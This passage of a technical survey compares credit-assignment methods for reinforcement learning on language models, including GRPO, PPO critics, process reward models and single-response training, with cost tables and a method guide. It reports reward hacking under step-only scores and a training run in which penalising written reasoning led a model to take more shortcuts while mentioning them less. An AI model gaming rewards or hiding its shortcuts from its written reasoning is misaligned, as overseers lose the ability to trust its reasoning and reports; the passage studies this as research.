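"Inevitably" is too strong for training that also checks answers, since outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented hacking in the main runs of Cheng and colleagues. PRIME instead keeps retraining its implicit reward model on new outcomes. Wu and colleagues also improved on GRPO by adding step scores, even before they divided those scores among tokens. These gains come from models of at most 27 billion parameters, so they do not show that PRMs would have helped DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

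The second objection also still applies. The 2026 grader for test generation was wrong about nearly a quarter of steps, even though its training data came from the same task.

### Errors that outcomes do not reveal

The main advantage of grading correctness is that the score does not depend on what the policy would do next. In the habitual error example, every exact advantage is 0, but a correctness grader can still give the "40" a score of 0.05.

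The policy may not learn to avoid the mistake even when the reward model detects it. If the step scores for "30" and "40" differ by 0.90, the average push on the log-odds is 0.14 when the policy writes "40" 20 percent of the time, but only 0.009 when it does so 99 percent of the time. If the policy never writes "30", the push is zero, and training needs another source of correct steps, such as solutions from a different model.

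In the harmless error example, the grader can flag the false claim about taxing the shirt first. Penalising a claim whose advantage is 0 changes the objective from correct answers to correct answers with sound reasoning, which is appropriate if people will rely on the reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, tests whether verifiers can detect flawed reasoning in mathematics and engineering. A verifier should accept a response only if the answer is right and the derivation consistently leads to it. Experts label the cases.

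Setlur and colleagues argue against rewarding each step for correctness, because a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. Penalising those steps could make it explore less.

A correctness score also omits information that a value contains. The "40" gets 0.05 whether the policy corrects such slips one time in ten or nine times in ten, and a true statement that only restates the problem gets the same 0.95 as one that solves it.

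### Computation that is not written down

A PRM can grade only the text, but the policy also computes in its internal activations. The policy might recall the answer from a similar problem and then write a valid derivation that played no part in finding it. The PRM would give every step a high score. The PRM could also reject a correct solution because the policy skipped a step in the text that it had computed internally.

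Training on the written reasoning can widen this gap between text and computation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run illustrates the risk of penalising what a model writes before its answer, although it was not a PRM experiment, because the penalty targeted shortcuts and did not grade the steps of a solution.

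Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

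In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the first run. A PRM that penalises mistakes in written steps could similarly encourage a model to leave out doubtful steps, because omitting one can raise the score as much as correcting it.

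## Compute costs and when a critic pays

A finer credit signal is worth using only if it improves the policy more than using the same compute for extra responses with uniform credit would. Most comparisons so far match the number of training steps or responses, so they leave out the resources needed to update a second model, pretrain it and label its data.

### The cost of one training step

Every method must generate responses and update the policy. For each token, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and a backward pass takes about four, so an update takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Generation takes only as much arithmetic as one forward pass, but it is much slower because the model produces tokens one at a time. In Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent experiments, generation took about 80 percent of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours.

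The table uses that split and sets a GRPO step at 100 units of compute, with 80 for generation and 20 for the update, so an extra forward pass takes about 7. The memory figures assume a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter if it is being trained and 2 if it is used only for inference. The compute and memory figures are estimates calculated from these numbers. The last column gives published figures for comparison, and a dash marks a row with only estimates.

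| Method | Cost per step | Extra memory | One-off cost | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 100 | None | None | 80 percent generation (estimated) |
| Entropy or surprisal weights | Just over 100 | None | None | – |
| Divergence weights | 107 | 14 GB | None | – |
| Adapter residuals | 110 | None | None | – |
| Value head | 120 to 140 | Up to 112 GB | Pretraining | 1.2 to 1.4 times GRPO (estimated) |
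| Generative critic | About 250 | At least 112 GB | Example reasoning, pretraining | About 2.1 times PPO (authors' cost analysis) |
| Process reward model | 107 | 14 GB | Step labels, training | – |
| Sampled continuations | About 2,600 | None | None | Iterations about 5 times slower (measured) |

The figure for adapter residuals is 10 units instead of 7 because LoRA training does not compute weight gradients for the frozen matrices. Its update therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and the extra pass increases that by half. The range for the value head covers one or two critic updates per policy update. The generative critic's figure is the lower PPO figure multiplied by the ratio that Shan and colleagues report. The last row assumes nine continuations from each of seven boundaries inside a response, which adds the equivalent of 31.5 full responses. The measured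 slowdown comes from the graph experiments of Prakash and Buvanesh, which used a different sampling setup.

These figures depend on the task. If generation took only half of a GRPO step, an extra forward pass would take 17 units and a value head at least 50.

A critic's memory needs can also make training slower. Yang and colleagues trained their terminal agent and its equally large critic on the same GPUs by moving one network out of GPU memory while the other was in use. They didn't have to buy more hardware, but the two networks could not train at the same time.

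Compute that is spent only once is easy to overlook. Wei and colleagues put critic pretraining at about 0.5 GPU-hours for their mathematics runs and about 50 for their terminal agents. For a process reward model, producing the step labels may use the most compute, and it can take far more than training a model on outcomes alone.

### A model of when GRPO catches up

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (the number of responses in each policy update), the complexity of the task, and how heavily PPO relied on its critic's later predictions.

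Their explanation concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers largely ignore its size. An estimator's *alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true policy gradient. Its *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of its gradient for a single response divided by the squared length of its average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

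c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise, but the cosine can never rise above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers c, and a good critic lowers ν. If PPO is ahead at small batches and GRPO has the better alignment, the two curves cross at

B* = (c_PPO² · ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² · ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

Take some invented values. GRPO without the division by σ has an alignment of 1, and suppose its noise scale is 2,000. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500. Then

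B* = (0.64 × 2,000 − 1 × 500) / (1 − 0.64) = 780 / 0.36 ≈ 2,170

PPO's expected cosine is higher than GRPO's with 128 responses (0.36 versus 0.25) but lower with 8,192 (0.78 versus 0.90). Lighter bootstrapping might give PPO an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1,000. Its cosine with 128 responses would then fall to 0.32, but GRPO would not overtake it until about 8,260 responses.

Longer tasks can also delay the crossover. Wei and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and the true gradient does not shrink, the upper limit on the noise scale of a simple estimator without a baseline grows in proportion to the number of actions. If both methods' noise scales doubled, B* would also double.

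They tested the model on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (controlling a running robot), and estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO there, and its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the model would predict better results from GRPO at every batch size.

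### What happened in training

The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems (responses of up to 4,096 tokens) and Qwen3.5-4B as a terminal agent (contexts of up to 65,536 tokens). PPO used the length-adaptive λ from VAPO, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
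|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
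| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. On mathematics, with batches of 1,024 or more responses, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with versions that bootstrapped less. On terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO only at a batch size of 2,048. The mathematics scores are averages over three training seeds, but each terminal score comes from a single training run, so its published error does not include variation between runs.

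The control tasks show the effect of length more directly. In Pendulum, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to outperform heavily bootstrapped PPO with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at 65,536, the largest batch tested.

These results provide limited evidence about token-level credit, partly because they cannot separate the effect of a small batch from that of a small training set. All runs within a setting had the same number of updates, so runs with small batches also used far less data. In mathematics, 800 updates use 3,200 responses at a batch size of 4 and about 3.3 million at 4,096.

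GRPO also covered fewer prompts. A batch of 128 responses on terminal tasks included 8 tasks with 16 responses each under GRPO, while PPO had 128 different tasks. Part of PPO's lead may come from this wider coverage, but the experiments include no method that uses one response per prompt without a critic. Changing GRPO's group size would probably not have helped much, since the sizes used were close to the best in gradient tests on mathematics and control tasks.

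In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the critic's benefit came from its role as a baseline rather than from using its later predictions to isolate each action's effect.

The critics for terminal tasks also saw the grading tests and target state, and those for mathematics saw the answer and a solution. Removing this extra information in mathematics changed the test average by at most 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues do not report the same comparison for terminal tasks, where a critic without the extra information might do worse.

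### Results at equal compute

On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 roughly matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO while using 18 to 29 percent less compute. On mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 was among the most efficient options at small budgets. GRPO with a batch of 1,024 reached the highest average score there and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

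The 91-hour figure excludes critic pretraining because several runs shared it. A developer training one agent would need another 50 hours, for a total of 141. That is still well under half of GRPO's 342 hours, but the saving is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

The estimates also leave out processor time for the sandboxes in which agents run commands. Counting it would favour PPO at small budgets, because a run with a quarter of the responses needs about a quarter of the sandbox time. The estimates omit idle GPU time too, which can be a large part of the real cost of long agent tasks.

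### Why long agent tasks revived critics

GRPO cannot compute any advantage for a prompt until every response in its group has finished. If one response in ten runs very long, 57 percent of groups of eight contain at least one long response. *Asynchronous* training keeps GPUs busy by generating new responses while the policy updates, but finished responses still have to wait for the rest of their group. The policy keeps changing while they wait, so the data comes from an increasingly outdated version. The *policy lag* is the number of updates between the version that wrote a response and the current one.

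Group baselines also require several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A deployed agent may get only one attempt, because a user's request or the state of a live system may not recur. A critic can provide a baseline for a single response.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a method called SAO around this idea in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. SAO samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as the response is complete. The critic starts from large-scale pretraining, updates twice for each policy update, and keeps its attention layers frozen, which made its gradients smaller and steadier. The advantage formula skips text returned by tools and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next. SAO also drops tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them.

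Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with batches of 128 and responses of up to 128,000 tokens. On AIME 2025 with a Python tool, SAO scored 97.3 percent, and ordinary GRPO scored 84.2 percent before it collapsed at about step 160. Adding SAO's rule for dropping tokens, which handles outdated data, raised GRPO to 93.5 percent. That rule therefore accounts for most of the 13.1-point gap, and the critic and single responses together account for at most 3.8 points.

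SAO also provides a rare direct comparison of token-level and turn-level credit. After 400 steps, training with token-level values reached 89.8 percent on AIME 2025, while training with a single value per turn reached 85.8 or 87.3 percent, depending on how that value was computed. On the harder BeyondAIME, token-level values led by at least 4 points. The turn-level versions also used a different λ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of credit granularity.

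### Without the pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method without it, in a version called LiSAO that starts the critic from the policy and warms it up for only 10 steps. With Qwen3-4B, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 11.1 points after 200 steps of single-turn mathematics and by 6.0 points after 100 steps with a Python tool. By step 500, it was 1.7 points behind on single-turn problems and 1.4 points ahead with the tool. Its critic predicted less accurately than a constant until about step 30 in the single-turn setting and step 36 with the tool.

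Their own method, Li²SAO, avoids relying on an untrained critic:

1. Sample eight responses per prompt and train the policy with GRPO advantages.
2. At the same time, train the critic to predict how each response's reward differs from its group's average, and to rank successes above failures.
3. Once the critic explains more than 20 percent of the variation within groups and orders more than 65 percent of pairs correctly for ten steps in a row, switch to one response per prompt. The switch cannot happen before step 60 and happens by step 150 in any case.

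The switch came at step 142 on single-turn problems and step 137 with the tool. At step 500, Li²SAO averaged 67.0 and 64.6 percent on three years of AIME problems, compared with GRPO's 63.6 and 61.8. GRPO used a different clipping rule, so part of this lead may come from how the methods handle outdated tokens.

Bai and colleagues also measured the time for 500 steps on eight GPUs.

| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Single-turn, hours | With Python tool, hours |
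|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| LiSAO | 4 and 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 | 33.1 |

Training a critic took less time overall than waiting for GRPO's groups of responses. Even when GRPO used its faster division of GPUs, LiSAO took 13 percent less time on single-turn problems and 10 percent less with the tool. On single-turn problems, GRPO's responses became the longest, which explains some of the difference. With the tool, LiSAO's responses were the longest late in training, so shorter responses are a less likely explanation for the time it saved.

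### Single responses without a critic

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither groups nor a critic. It subtracts the average reward of the whole batch from each response's reward, and every response in the batch answers a different prompt. This baseline ignores difficulty. If the batch average is 0.50, a correct answer to a problem that the policy solves 90 percent of the time gets +0.50, instead of the +0.10 it would get with a per-prompt average. But the same number of responses covers more prompts than it would with groups.

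Two other rules keep training stable. The method discards a whole response if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have changed too much on average. It also gives every response equal weight, whatever its length. When Hu and colleagues gave every token equal weight instead, long failed responses dominated the updates. Within about 150 steps, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8 to 45.3 percent.

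FlashREINFORCE remained stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a policy lag of about 4, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model at a lag of 8. The table compares it with the other two single-response approaches. In the SAO rows, GRPO uses SAO's token-dropping rule, and in the FlashREINFORCE row, the comparison method uses the same loss with a group average as the baseline.

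| Single-response method | Critic | Test | GRPO or group average | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAO | Pretrained | AIME 2025 with Python, 30B | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| SAO | Pretrained | SWE-bench Verified, 30B | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| LiSAO | Started from policy | AIME 2024–2026, 4B | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| LiSAO | Started from policy | AIME 2024–2026 with Python, 4B | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| LiSAO | Started from policy | SWE-bench Verified, 30B | 24.6 | 25.4 |
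| FlashREINFORCE | None | AIME 2024–2025, 1.5B | 30.6 | 30.4 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix, so LiSAO's lead of 0.8 points is a difference of four issues, which could easily be due to chance. Li²SAO reached 27.2 percent on the same test.

FlashREINFORCE shows that training on single responses does not by itself require a critic. However, this result comes from single-turn mathematics, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a value model could refine credit across the turns of a longer task. The closest direct comparison is a simulated writing task in which Hou and colleagues changed the preferred style during training. SAO adapted faster and earned more reward than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. But after the change, that average still included rewards from the old preference, whereas FlashREINFORCE uses only the current batch.

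### What developers of large models report

DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, which uses no critic. Wei and colleagues say that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, but two reports from 2026 describe critics in large agent models. In one, Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token.

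The other model is T1, a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent that Yang and colleagues trained with PPO on one response per task. At each step they started 560 attempts, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. This saved time but slightly biased training against long attempts. Reinforcement learning raised T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4 to 64.0 percent.

Neither model relies heavily on changes in the critic's predictions from one token to the next. T1 sets λ to 1, and the published SAO settings use α = 1.5, which gives the final reward a weight of about one half even at the first token of a long response. Both reports show that a critic can work at this scale, but neither compares the large model with a version trained without a critic. Two developers are also too few to show what the industry generally does.

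### Choosing a method

The steps below start with the conditions that rule out a method, followed by those that only make one preferable. The batch sizes come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and may differ for larger models.

1. **Check that rewards vary.** If nearly every attempt at a task fails, a critic will not help, so use easier tasks or a reward for partial success. Yang and colleagues' first run with pass-or-fail rewards never beat its starting model. T1 succeeded with a reward based on the number of tests passed, although it also had different tasks and a pretrained critic.

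2. **For single-turn problems with checkable answers, use uniform credit if each update can include about 1,000 responses.** This branch has the best support. At that size, GRPO tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO over three seeds and cost less. GRPO also finished ahead of LiSAO on single-turn mathematics.

3. **With smaller batches, consider a value head if memory allows.** Pretrain it, train it on actual rewards and set α between 0.5 and 1.5. Lightly bootstrapped PPO had higher average scores than GRPO at every batch size up to 256 in mathematics and 512 on terminal tasks. The terminal evidence is weaker because it comes from single runs whose critics saw the grading tests.

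4. **For long tasks with uneven completion times, or tasks that cannot be repeated, use one response per prompt.** If only one model fits in memory, subtract the batch average. If a critic also fits, pretrain it. Where tasks can be repeated, starting with groups as in Li²SAO is an alternative to pretraining. SAO and Li²SAO support using a critic here, but their comparisons with GRPO also change how training handles outdated data.

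5. **If reference answers or hidden tests exist, let the critic see them.** At λ = 1 this adds no bias, and it helped more on Sudoku than in ordinary mathematics.

6. **Use a process reward model only if good step labels exist and some final answers can be checked.** The reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues saw with step scores alone is the reason for the second condition. Stop training if step scores rise while checked accuracy falls.

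7. **If memory rules out a second model, treat token weights as an experiment.** Entropy filters usually help in mathematics, while the only published test of ARCA was too small to rank it against uniform credit. Compare either with shuffled weights, and save sampled continuations for checking a small set of tokens.
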